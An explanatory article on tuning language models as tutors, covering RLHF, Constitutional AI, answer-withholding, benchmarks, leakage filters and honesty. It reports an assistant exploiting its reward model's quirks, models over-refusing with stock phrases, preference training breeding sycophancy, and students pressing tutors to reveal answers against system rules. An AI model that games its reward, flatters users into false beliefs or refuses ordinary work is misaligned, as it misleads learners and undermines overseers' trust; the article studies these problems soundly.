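# Constitutional AI and RLHF for tutoring: tuning language models to be helpful, harmless and honest teachers

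## How assistants are tuned and how tutoring differs

A large language model learns from a huge body of writing to predict the next piece of text. With that training alone, it may make up facts, produce abusive text or ignore what the user asked for. Companies that build chat assistants therefore train the model further to make it helpful, honest and harmless. Two methods shaped this extra training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's replies, and training steers the model towards the kind they preferred. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises, revises and ranks replies using a list of written principles, the constitution, so AI feedback replaces much of the human feedback.

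Current practice grew out of papers from 2021 and 2022 that brought these methods to general-purpose assistants, but it has changed since. As of 2026, developers can also train directly on pairs of better and worse replies without building a separate scoring model, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). In January 2026, Anthropic released a new constitution to replace the list of principles in *Claude’s Constitution* (2023).

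A tutor has a different job from the assistant those papers describe. Someone who asks an assistant to fix a line of code usually wants the line fixed, but a student who asks about an equation needs to be able to solve the next one alone.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

The "helpful, honest and harmless" standard comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). In the paper's main definition, a helpful assistant makes a clear attempt to do the task or answer the question "as concisely and efficiently as possible". It asks for details when it lacks them, and ideally it redirects an ill-informed request. An honest assistant gives accurate information and is calibrated, meaning it is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. It is also honest about what it can do and what it knows. A harmless assistant avoids offensive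 or discriminatory language, declines to help with dangerous acts and takes care with advice that could have serious consequences.

An appendix to the same paper defines helpfulness more broadly, as always trying to do what is in people's "best interests". The two definitions agree for most requests, but they can differ for a student with homework, because the quickest answer may not be in the student's interest. Askell and colleagues also noted that if failing to provide a benefit counts as a harm, helpfulness and harmlessness become the same idea. They kept the terms separate because this makes it easier to tell active harm from a withheld benefit.

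Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mostly let the crowdworkers who compared replies decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, with the reminder that "lying isn't helpful". In practice, the standard was therefore the preferences of a few dozen people chatting with a model about tasks they chose themselves.

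A student has to solve 3(x+2)=15. She writes 3x+2=15, gets x=13/3 and asks a chat assistant for the answer. Her first line should be 3x+6=15, because the 3 multiplies everything in the bracket, and the correct answer is x=3. Here are four replies she might get, with a first verdict on each.

| Reply | Helpful? | Honest? | Harmless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A, the full solution:** "3x+6=15, so 3x=9 and x=3." | Yes, it answers the question | Yes | Seems so |
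| **B, a question:** "Look at the bracket again. What does the 3 multiply?" | Not if helping means answering | Yes | Yes |
| **C, praise:** "Nice work, you isolated x very neatly!" | Seems so to the student | No | Seems so |
| **D, a refusal:** "I don't help with homework." | No | Yes, if that is the rule | Only in the narrow sense |

The full solution is clearly the more helpful reply under the main definition, because it is accurate, short and inoffensive, and it is what she asked for. The question about the bracket does worse, even though many teachers would choose it. Askell and colleagues allow for follow-up questions that get the assistant information it needs, but a tutor who asks what the 3 multiplies already knows the answer. There is a clear case for the bracket question as the more helpful reply only under the "best interests" definition.

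The praise contains no false statement, since the student did isolate x correctly given the equation 3x+2=15. But it leaves her believing that 13/3 is the right answer, and Askell and colleagues count avoiding deception as part of honesty, including cases where a true statement creates a false belief. The refusal gives her nothing she could misuse, but it doesn't help her learn either.

### Learning from human comparisons

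RLHF began with simulated robots and Atari games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-step procedure for applying it to OpenAI's GPT-3, which produced InstructGPT.

The first step was supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote good replies to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate these demonstrations. For a tutor, the demonstrations would be good teaching turns, such as reply B.

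Next came the reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and a reply and puts out a single number. To train it, the contractors ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Write x for the prompt, y_w for the reply the person preferred, y_l for the one they liked less, and r for the reward model's score. The loss for one pair is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

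and training lowers its average over all pairs. The formula rests on an assumption that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model: the chance that a person prefers one reply to another depends only on the difference between their scores.

Suppose the reward model gives the full solution (A) a score of 1.5 and the bracket question (B) a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1+e⁻¹), or about 73%. If the labeller chose A, the loss is 0.31 and training barely changes the scores. If the labeller chose B, the loss is 1.31, about four times as large, and training pushes B's score up and A's down. Any preference for answering over teaching comes entirely from the labellers, not the formula. A labeller who imagines being in a hurry will choose differently from a maths teacher.

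The last step is reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The quantity to maximise, on average, is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π_RL is the probability with which the model in training writes reply y, and π_SFT is the probability under the supervised model it started from. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from that starting point, and β sets its strength. If training has made the full solution 20 times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 3. With β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.3, and the reward for A falls from 1.5 to 1.2. (Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some ordinary text prediction, because RLHF had made the model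 worse at several standard language tests.)

The penalty exists because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and an assistant optimised hard against it learns to exploit its errors. Bai and colleagues tested this by training separate reward models on two halves of their comparison data. They then optimised an assistant against one reward model and checked it with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to roughly 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores, a sign that the assistant was exploiting that model's quirks. It is less certain how much the drift penalty helps, since they set its coefficient to just 0.001 and suspected that it might be unnecessary.

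RLHF worked very well as measured by human preference. Labellers preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. But people can prefer replies that are wrong. Bai and colleagues did not expect their workers to do much fact-checking, and the workers often chose replies with web links that didn't work. In one test pair, the reward model scored a fluent but inaccurate account of American presidential elections far above a plain admission of ignorance. This is a bad sign for tutors trained on the same kind of data, since students are even less able than crowdworkers to spot a confident error.

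### Learning from written principles

Constitutional AI grew out of a problem with refusals. In the earlier RLHF project, workers collecting harmlessness data tried to provoke the model and then picked the *more* harmful of two replies. The resulting data contained examples of what to avoid but none of a thoughtful response to a difficult request. A flat "I can't answer that" scored well and was easy to learn. Some versions of the assistant recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Reply D, the refusal to help with homework, is an example of the same failure in the classroom.

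In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted an assistant that would refuse harmful requests and explain why. Their two-stage method starts from a model trained only for helpfulness, using RLHF.

The first stage is critique and revision. The researchers gave the model prompts designed to draw out harmful content, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model usually complied. They then told it to identify what was harmful in its reply, and then to rewrite the reply without the harm. Each prompt went through four rounds, each using a principle chosen at random from a set of 16. Finally, they fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful replies to keep it useful. The first revision usually removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and for large models, skipping them made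 little difference to the harmlessness scores. The researchers kept the critiques mainly because they make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

The second stage is reinforcement learning on AI rankings. The fine-tuned model writes two replies to a prompt. A separate feedback model compares them by answering a multiple-choice question based on a principle, such as which reply a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The probabilities it assigns to the two options become the label, so a pair might be labelled 70 to 30 rather than as a clear win. As in RLHF, developers then train a reward model on these comparisons and optimise the assistant against it.

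The original Constitutional AI method replaced human feedback with AI feedback only for harmlessness. Its reward model was trained on 182,831 comparisons that AI labelled for harmlessness and 135,296 that people labelled for helpfulness. Crowdworkers therefore still decided what "helpful" meant, as in RLHF, and that is the definition tutoring most needs to change. In theory, the same method can use a teaching principle. If the model is told to criticise any reply that does a step the student could do herself, revision should turn the full solution into something like the bracket question.

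Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than the RLHF versions, and it was almost never evasive. Some of that advantage came from the test instructions, which told workers to prefer a reply that explained itself over an evasive one when both were equally harmless. With too much training, the model also answered most hostile prompts with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for." Anthropic later described models trained this way as sometimes judgmental or annoying, and added principles against preachiness. A tutor that answered every sign error with a paragraph of reassurance would have much the same fault.

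### Why a tutor's goal lies beyond the reply

In InstructGPT's training, an episode ends once the model has written one reply to a prompt and the reward model has scored it. The reward for a tutor's reply is therefore settled before the student takes a quiz the next day. If the quiz includes 2(x+5)=16, a student who copied x=3 from the full solution may well write 2x+5=16 and lose the mark, while one who worked out for herself what the 3 multiplies has a better chance of writing 2x+10=16.

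Bai and colleagues' workers continued the conversation from whichever reply they chose, which is a little closer to tutoring. But they wanted the model to do something for them, and nobody checked afterwards what they could do without it.

In teaching, scaffolding is temporary support, such as a hint or a smaller question, that lets a learner do the next step alone. Psychologists first used the term in 1976 to describe how an adult guides a child through building a block pyramid that the child could not have finished without help. The teacher has to fit the support to the learner and withdraw it as the learner improves.

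The bracket question is a scaffold in this sense, but how good it is depends on what happens next. If the student replies that the 3 multiplies the x, the tutor needs a smaller step, such as asking her to try x=1 in both expressions. 3(1+2) is 9, while 3×1+2 is 5, so the two cannot be the same. If she is still lost, a worked example with different numbers may help her more than another question. Once she expands brackets correctly, the tutor should stop giving hints. Deciding how much to help at each point is known as the assistance dilemma, and scoring a single reply cannot resolve it.

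Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024) built a tutor called LearnLM-Tutor on Google's Gemini model. In *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, they argued that training models to be "helpful" in the usual sense is often at odds with learning, since students can get homework answers without the practice and come away with an illusion of mastery. The educators they interviewed wanted tutors, human or AI, to ask questions that uncover misunderstandings and to avoid giving away solutions too early. The three adults whom the team followed closely through a Python course took pride in doing things themselves and also did not want the tutor to reveal too much.

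Jurenka and colleagues first tried instructing an existing assistant to teach, without further training. This worked for simple matters such as matching vocabulary to a pupil's grade level, but the results were inconsistent, which the team attributed partly to habits fixed by the model's earlier training. They turned to supervised fine-tuning instead. Later that year, the LearnLM Team at Google, in *LearnLM* (2024), mixed teaching data into all the stages described above: supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. Each teaching conversation opened with an instruction describing the desired behaviour, so that the model could learn to withhold an answer from a pupil without doing the same to other users. The team found reinforcement learning much more effective than supervised fine-tuning for this, because people comparing responses can pick up fine differences in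 how a tutor follows an instruction over a long conversation.

These tuning methods can therefore be applied to teaching, but they lack a good target. Jurenka and colleagues held that successful fine-tuning needs plenty of high-quality data and a good measure of success, and that education had neither. A labeller who compares the full solution with the bracket question can say which one reads like better teaching, but can't see which student will get 2(x+5)=16 right.

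## Helpfulness: when a tutor should give or withhold an answer

The student who turned 3(x+2)=15 into 3x+2=15 and asked for the answer may leave the chat satisfied, with a solved problem, or able to solve 2(x+5)=16 by herself the next day. "Helpful" can mean any of these, and for most uses of an assistant the difference hardly matters.

It matters a lot for this student. The full solution (reply A) solves the problem and will probably please her. It may also teach her something if she checks it against her own working and notices a 6 where she wrote a 2, but not if she only copies x=3. The bracket question (reply B) leaves the problem unsolved and may well irritate her, especially if the homework is due in ten minutes. But she has to find the 6 herself to answer it, and that is better practice for the next day.

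### The argument for withholding

The usual case for a tutor that holds back answers has three premises:

1. Feedback on single replies favours complete answers.
2. Models trained on that feedback hand over solutions.
3. Students who receive solutions do worse later without help.

Even if all of this is true, it only shows that giving students solutions is bad. A tutor that withholds solutions could still leave students no better off.

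There is little direct evidence that raters prefer complete answers. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (Kadir, 2026) reports a small test in which three people rated an AI tutor's replies before and after a filter replaced any that gave too much away. All three rated the filtered versions less helpful, by 0.5 to 0.75 points on a five-point scale. But the filter substituted stock phrases, so the raters may have marked the replies down for blandness rather than for the missing answer. Google's work on LearnLM also suggests that the preference for complete answers applies only to general-purpose feedback, since raters who judge a tutor against teaching instructions can reward it for withholding an answer.

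There is better evidence that current models over-help. In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues placed language models in real tutoring sessions at moments that experienced teachers had picked out. Told only to use what it knew about great tutoring, GPT-5.5 gave more help than the moment called for 83% of the time. Human tutors also over-helped, at about half of the same moments. Preference training is a plausible cause of the models' over-helping, but the researchers did not compare the models with versions that lacked it.

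### The school trial

The main evidence that students who receive solutions do worse later is a randomised trial by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The trial involved nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Each class had four 90-minute maths sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's curriculum.

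In every session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised on set problems and then took a closed-book exam without laptops. Each exam question tested the same concept as one of the practice problems. The groups differed only in what they could use during practice. One had its textbook and notes. Another had a GPT-4 chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT, prompted to tutor the student through the problem and follow the student's instructions carefully. The last had GPT-4 with safeguards. It was prompted to give hints and never the full solution, and its prompt included a correct solution and the teachers' notes on common mistakes.

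| Condition during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Unguarded chatbot | 13.7 higher (+48%) | 5.4 lower (−17%) |
| Guarded chatbot | 36.1 higher (+127%) | 0.4 lower (no clear difference) |

The unguarded chatbot therefore helped students solve problems but left them worse at solving similar ones alone. The loss of 5.4 points has a standard error of 2.2, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 1 to 10 points. Students who used the unguarded chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who used the guarded one overestimated how well they had done on the exam.

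The evidence suggests that students copied answers from the unguarded chatbot. Their most common message to it was a plain request for the answer. Arithmetic slips in its answers lowered practice scores about as much as faulty reasoning did, although students should have caught the slips more easily. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, was often wrong. When Bastani and colleagues asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. But its tendency to reason badly on a practice problem had no clear effect on how students did on the matching exam question. If students did copy, a more accurate model would not solve the problem and might make copying more tempting.

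The trial is weaker evidence for withholding itself, because the guarded chatbot also had correct solutions and teachers' notes, and nobody tested a chatbot that had those but could still give answers. The safeguards prevented the loss but produced no gain over the textbook. The exam came in the same session as the practice, so the scores don't measure what students could still do weeks later.

Other results fit only partly. In a study of 148 students by Chen, Mackey and colleagues (2025), those given a system that reviewed their proofs and answered mathematical questions improved on homework compared with a control group, but their exam results did not differ significantly. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper that FutureEd has reported on, links AI use to students skipping the thinking that leads to learning. It has not yet been peer reviewed.

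### When withholding does harm

A student who has never expanded a bracket has no method to recall, so if a tutor asks her what the number outside it multiplies, she has to guess. A worked example shows her the method first. Educational psychologists have long found that beginners in subjects like algebra often learn more from studying worked examples than from trying to solve the same problems themselves, and that this advantage shrinks as they gain skill.

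AI-written explanations can also help people learn. Pardos, Bhandari and Carvalho (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to algebra or statistics problems with ChatGPT's help, human-written help or none. Only ChatGPT's help produced significantly larger learning gains than no help, but the two kinds of help did not differ significantly.

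Different conditions may explain why this result seems to contradict the Turkish trial. Pardos and colleagues recruited adults online and gave them prepared hints. The Turkish students could ask a chatbot anything, and their practice scores counted towards their grades, so they had good reason to ask for answers and copy them. Students who only need the final answer may learn nothing from an explanation because they don't study it.

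The other danger is that a stuck student gives up. The guarded chatbot in Turkey was told to offer no help until the student had shown some work, which is hard for someone who can't begin. The teachers allowed for this in their notes on a problem about parallel lines, which told the chatbot to start by asking a student who had made no progress what she knew about the lines' slopes. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) argues that if a tutor refuses too often, students will go back to an unguarded chatbot and suffer the harm the tutor was meant to prevent.

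Withholding answers does not guarantee learning either. According to The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor*, students using tutors designed not to give away answers have not consistently learned more than students working without AI. One of the researchers on a later trial told Knowledge at Wharton that both groups had the same answer-withholding tutor, and that adapting the practice problems to each student raised final exam scores by about 0.15 standard deviations.

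### The assistance dilemma

In 2007, the researchers Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven coined the term "assistance dilemma" for the choice between giving and withholding help. Help spares a learner wasted time and frustration but takes away the chance to work something out. Withholding help preserves that chance but risks wasting the learner's time and frustrating them.

A small calculation shows why no fixed rule will do. Suppose that finding a step herself is worth 10 units of learning to the student, having it explained is worth 4, and failing to find it is worth nothing. A hint makes success more likely but leaves her less to discover, so success after a hint is worth 8. (The numbers are invented.)

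Suppose a student gains 10 points from finding a step alone, 8 from finding it with a hint, 4 from having it explained and nothing if she doesn't find it. A beginner with a 5% chance alone and a 20% chance with a hint gains an average of 0.5 from silence and 1.6 from a hint, so the tutor should explain. If her chances are 30% and 60%, a hint is best, at 4.8 against 3 for silence. Once they reach 80% and 95%, the tutor should stay silent, because silence is worth 8 and a hint 7.6. A fixed rule such as never explaining or always hinting therefore doesn't suit every student. In practice the tutor doesn't know any of these numbers and has to guess them from the conversation.

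Many tests of AI tutors reward only one side of this trade-off, for instance by penalising every revealed answer. Zhang and colleagues built the TutorMoments benchmark to test whether a tutor's help suits the moment. They started from online one-to-one sessions, mostly in maths, between human tutors and American pupils in grades 2 to 7. Experienced maths teachers identified moments where the tutor should have made the work easier to approach (which the benchmark counts as scaffolding) or demanded more, for example by asking the pupil to explain a correct answer.

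The test replays 520 of these moments, half of each kind. An AI tutor reads the real conversation up to that point and takes the next three turns, with a simulated student replying in between. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, then decides whether the tutor gave support, demanded more or helped too much. A tutor that helps too much fails that test case, whatever else it does.

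Each model took the test with two prompts. The plain prompt asked it to use everything it knew about great tutoring. The detailed prompt explained the trade-off between support and challenge and told the model to adapt to the student. The table gives percentages for the plain prompt first, then the detailed prompt.

| Tutor | Right support when needed | Right challenge when ready | Avoided helping too much |
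|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62 → 86 | 21 → 83 | 46 → 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73 → 90 | 22 → 71 | 55 → 85 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 → 77 | 5 → 53 | 17 → 67 |
| Human tutors (no prompt) | 46 | 18 | 50 |

With the plain prompt, every model was much worse at challenging a student than at supporting one. The detailed prompt improved all three scores for every model tested, so the models can teach better than they do by default. But that prompt also included a rough description of what earns a high score on the test. The human scores shouldn't be used as a benchmark for good teaching, because the teachers had been asked to look for moments that went badly.

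A high score can also come from doing the same thing everywhere. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by comparing the mix of moves a tutor made at the two kinds of moment, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{KL}(S \,\|\, R) = \sum_i S_i \log \frac{S_i}{R_i}$$

Here S_i is the share of a tutor's moves of type i when the student needs support, and R_i is the share when the student is ready for more. The result is zero if the two mixes are identical. For Claude Opus 4.8, the result barely rose with the detailed prompt, from 0.173 to 0.181, while the score for challenging students quadrupled. The detailed prompt seems to have changed how that model taught in general more than how much its teaching differed between the two situations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adapted more, and its result rose from 0.143 to 0.310.

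The judge is another weak point. On transcripts held back for checking, it found only 55% of the cases where teachers had said the tutor demanded more of the student. When several teachers commented on whether a moment called for more challenge, they all agreed only 63% of the time. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested whether tutors that score well produce students who learn more.

### What counts as giving the answer away

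A tutor can give the answer away without stating it. Kadir uses the term "pedagogical leakage" for when a tutor reveals too much too early, and his definition covers three forms. Full leakage gives the final answer, as in "x=3". Partial leakage gives a decisive step, as in "your first line should be 3x+6=15", after which only routine work remains. Trivialising leakage narrows the problem so much that the student no longer has to work out the key step, as in "the 3 multiplies both terms, so what is 3 times 2?" The student can answer that question without understanding brackets.

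Whether a reply leaks the answer depends on the learner and the purpose. "What is 3 times 2?" would be a real question for a child learning to multiply. Giving the full solution is not a leak when the tutor has good reason to, such as after the learner has made an honest attempt and failed.

Withholding is also different from refusing. A tutor that withholds the answer gives the student something else to work with, as the bracket question does. The refusal (reply D, "I don't help with homework") doesn't reveal the answer either, but it gives her nothing to work with. Pisan points out that a tutor's position is unusual, because safety training normally teaches a model to refuse content it shouldn't produce at all. A tutor holds back a harmless answer from a student who can see that the tutor could give it and who may be getting frustrated.

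### Holding the line with instructions

The simplest way to make a model withhold answers is to tell it to. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) announced a ChatGPT setting that responds with guiding questions and hints instead of giving answers outright. At launch it ran on system instructions, which are standing directions the model receives along with the conversation. OpenAI wrote them with teachers and other specialists. The company acknowledged that this approach would lead to some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes, and said it planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. Students can switch study mode off mid-conversation, so it only works for those who choose to keep it on.

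A school may want a rule that students can't switch off. Whether a model keeps to one depends on what Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI call the instruction hierarchy, the order in which a model ranks conflicting instructions. The system's instructions come first, then the developer's, then the user's. (Who should be allowed to set the rule in the first place is a question for a tutor's written principles.)

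*OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub* describes how OpenAI tests whether a model will withhold an answer. The model acts as a maths tutor and is told not to give away the solution, while a user tries to get it anyway. It passes if it does not reveal the answer. In figures that OpenAI published with Guo and colleagues' work in March 2026, GPT-5-Mini passed 96% of the time when the rule was in the system's instructions and 97% when it was in the developer's. After further training on conflicts between instructions, it passed 99% of the time in both cases.

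These are high rates, but a student can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of working, ten attempts would get the answer about a third of the time. At 1%, they would succeed about one time in ten. Passing also doesn't show good teaching, since the flat refusal would get full marks. Guo and colleagues warn that a model trained on such conflicts can learn to refuse too much as a shortcut.

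### Enforcing the rule from outside the model

Developers can also penalise leaked answers in the reward during training, but Pisan leaves the model unchanged and builds the controls around it. His tutor serves two undergraduate data structures courses in which students program in C++. It divides help into eight levels, from H0 to H7. The table shows these levels adapted to the bracket problem.

| Rung | Kind of help | What it might look like for 3(x+2)=15 |
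|---|---|---|
| H0 | Acknowledge and encourage | "You've made a start. Let's look at it together." |
| H1 | Restate the problem | "We want the x that makes 3(x+2) equal to 15." |
| H2 | Point to a concept | "Look at your notes on expanding brackets." |
| H3 | Ask about the very next step | "What does the 3 multiply?" |
| H4 | Describe the approach in words | "Multiply everything in the bracket, then get x alone." |
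| H5 | Work through a different problem | "2(x+4)=18, so 2x+8=18, 2x=10 and x=5." |
| H6 | Give an outline with gaps | "3x + __ = 15, so 3x = __ and x = __." |
| H7 | Give the full solution | "3x+6=15, so 3x=9 and x=3." |

Before each reply, an ordinary program limits how much help the tutor can give. It uses records of what the student has mastered and does not read her messages, so nothing she writes can raise the limit. The limit is higher for weaker students than for stronger ones, much as the assistance dilemma suggests. Students get almost no help during the system's exams. Outside exams, a student who shows her own faulty code can always get at least a description of the approach, and an instructor can allow full solutions.

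The language model then drafts a reply within the limit. A rule-based detector removes any solution code it recognises. On risky turns, an LLM judge compares the draft with the limit and can approve it, block it or send it back for revision. The judge doesn't receive the student's message either, which makes it harder to manipulate.

Pisan tested the tutor on scripted students, some of whom asked honestly for help while others pressed for the answer. He set four requirements. No solution code could reach a student, and no one could pass an exam by tricking the system. When students pressed for the answer, at least 95% of replies had to stay within the limit. For honest requests, the judge could send back no more than 5% of replies and block none outright. The last requirement matters because a tutor that refused everyone would easily meet the other three.

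In the first run, the judge sent back 43% of replies to honest requests, and only 54% of replies seemed to stay within the limit. The second figure was too low because the stronger model that checked the replies couldn't see the course materials the tutor had used, so it rejected legitimate citations. The real rate was about 77%. The tutor itself also had problems. The limit for confident students with faulty code was too low to allow any useful hint. Under pressure, the model gave out fragments of code. After Pisan stopped that, it began naming the exact error in plain words, which did the debugging for the student.

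By the final run the tutor met all four requirements. The judge sent back none of the replies to honest requests, and every reply stayed within the limit. But each run had only about two dozen turns, and Pisan had fixed failures on the same kind of scripted conversation he used for testing. A tutor that broke the limit one time in ten would still pass 24 independent turns about 8% of the time. No real students took part. Pisan plans a trial that compares no tutor, the guarded tutor and a version that can explain fully, with a test two weeks after the unit. That would help isolate the effect of withholding, which the Turkish trial could not do.

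Kadir's system is similar but puts more weight on record-keeping. Before the model writes a reply, a separate component chooses one of five limits on help, from only drawing out the student's next step to giving a full worked answer. A full answer needs permission from an instructor's record, an accessibility plan or the platform's policy, and students can't grant it themselves. A checker then compares the draft with the limit and substitutes a stock reply if the draft goes too far. In a stricter mode, a language model also checks whether the answer has leaked gradually over the conversation. The system logs each decision, so developers can trace a leak to the choice of limit, the model's wording or the checks.

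Kadir had three LLM judges check 599 draft replies from a Gemini 3.5 tutor, and a majority of the judges flagged 181 as leaking. With the strictest filter, a majority flagged none, but the filter had replaced 581 of the 599 drafts, and average helpfulness fell from 1.92 to 1.30 on a scale from 1 to 2. That scale measures how helpful a reply looks, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that students learn less. Still, a tutor that gives stock replies 97% of the time has lost most of the benefit of using a language model. A Gemini 2.5 tutor with a carefully written prompt and no filter balanced leaks and helpfulness far better, with 19 replies flagged and a helpfulness score of 1.90, though the comparison isn't exact because the underlying model was different.

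In a second test, which used new problems and included students' attempts to get the answer, Kadir's filter cut the number of conversations that leaked it from 42 to 8 out of 480. Human raters who looked at a sample also found about half as many leaks after filtering, 16 out of 119 replies compared with 32 out of 117. But the LLM judges caught only about one in ten of the replies that most of the human raters considered leaks, so the strict filter's score of zero does not mean that no answers got through.

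## Honesty: student mistakes, tutor mistakes and false praise

A filter that stops the tutor from revealing x=3 doesn't make the rest of its reply true. The tutor could withhold the answer and still tell the student that her incorrect first line, 3x+2=15, is good.

Askell and colleagues defined honesty for an assistant that mostly supplies information. A tutor also judges a student's work and often withholds something it knows. Its honesty consists of four duties, which the table applies to the student working on 3(x+2)=15.

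| Duty | Keeping it | Breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the work truly | Seeing that 3x+2=15 is wrong, and that x+2=5 would be a valid first line | Rejecting x+2=5 because the answer key starts with 3x+6=15 |
| Say so clearly | "Look at the bracket again. What does the 3 multiply?" | "Nice work, you isolated x very neatly!" |
| Admit errors and doubts | "I misread your second line. It was right." | Changing the verdict without mentioning it |
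| Be open about withholding | "I know the answer, but I'd like you to find it." | "I can't work this one out either." |

A tutor can judge the work correctly but fail to tell the student about a mistake, as with the praise in reply C. Tutors can be clear about mistakes without being blunt. When students doubt their own ability, Kakarla, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Assess Tutors' Performance*, recommend that tutors guide them to notice the error and let them correct it themselves. Under the scoring rules in *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a guiding question counts as recognising a mistake if it targets that mistake. The bracket question therefore passes, but "Can you go through your steps again?" does not, because a tutor could ask any student that.

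### Is withholding the answer dishonest?

The objection to the bracket question is that the tutor responds as if it needed the student to explain what the 3 multiplies, when it already has the answer and she has asked for it. If honesty required sharing every relevant fact on request, every hint would be slightly dishonest.

Few people hold teachers to that standard, and for good reason. Deceiving someone means giving them a false belief, or trying to, and the student who gets the bracket question lacks a piece of information but believes nothing false. She knows that she asked for x and didn't get it. She also knows that teachers ask questions they can answer, so the question doesn't suggest that the tutor is ignorant.

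Silence can deceive a student who has reason to read something into it. Suppose a tutor usually points out mistakes, but when a student submits 13/3, which is wrong, it moves on to the next problem. She will conclude that 13/3 was right, although the tutor has said nothing untrue. A tutor can therefore usually withhold the correct answer honestly, but it is much more likely to deceive her if it withholds whether her own answer is right. It can wait to tell her if she knows it is waiting, for example by saying, "Finish the problem, and then we'll check it together."

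A student who opens an ordinary chat assistant expects answers, and if she gets only questions she may decide that the model can't do algebra. In *An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor* (2025), some students were frustrated when the tutor refused to answer directly, while others relied on its output uncritically. The report recommends transparency for both problems, and one sentence at the start of a session would probably be enough. However, a student who knows that the tutor has the answer has more reason to press for it.

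### Four hard cases

A human teacher who says "Hmm, I've forgotten what the 3 does" is usually feigning ignorance, and the class knows it. A student talking to an AI has less reason to assume this, because language models really do get algebra wrong. If she takes the tutor at its word, she believes something false about it, and later she can't tell its real doubt from pretended doubt. The tutor can get the same benefit without pretending by saying "Explain it to me as if I'd never seen a bracket."

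**Deliberate mistakes.** Asking a student which of three lines is wrong is an ordinary exercise that deceives nobody, but an unannounced mistake can deceive. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a course in which students configured their own chatbots. When a student's configuration scored poorly, the system rewrote the chatbot's replies to be fluent but wrong. The interface gave no sign of this, and students couldn't turn it off. The researchers wanted to see whether students would notice unreliable output, and a warning beside each wrong reply would have spoiled the test. A tutor could keep most of the benefit of such a test by telling students at the start that some replies will be wrong, and correcting each one afterwards so that students who miss a mistake don't learn it.

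**Simplifications.** "You can't take the square root of a negative number" is false once a student meets complex numbers, but a tutor can make it true by adding "with the numbers we're using." Some simplifications are harder to fix, and a tutor that listed every exception would be useless to a beginner. A reasonable test is whether the simplification gives right answers for the problems the student is working on, and whether the tutor will say that it has limits if she asks.

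**Encouragement for poor work.** Suppose the student has failed three times and is close to giving up. Reply C's praise is accurate, but it leaves out the mistake. "You solved your equation correctly, but the first line has a slip in the bracket" keeps the praise and points out the mistake. Some evidence suggests that warmth alone doesn't impress people who judge teaching. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) compared replies from tutors and language models to the same student errors. Replies that pressed for accuracy and reasoning tended to get higher quality ratings, while replies with more polite language tended to get lower ones. These are correlations with ratings, so they don't show that politeness reduces learning.

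### Why preference training can produce sycophancy

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, for example by accepting wrong work. RLHF can produce it even if the people comparing replies only slightly prefer agreement.

Suppose the student wrongly insists that her first line is right. Labellers compare a reply that agrees with her and a reply that corrects her, and 60% choose the one that agrees. Some of them may have missed the error, and others may find agreement more pleasant. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the agreeing reply's reward is then higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

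Reinforcement learning doesn't reproduce the 60:40 split. It looks for the replies with the highest reward, less the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In theory, the best possible result is

$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.41/β). With β at 0.1, that is a factor of about 58. A model that agreed with the student half the time before training would end up agreeing about 98% of the time. Real training stops short of this optimum, and the 60% is invented, but the calculation shows how a mild preference can turn into a habit.

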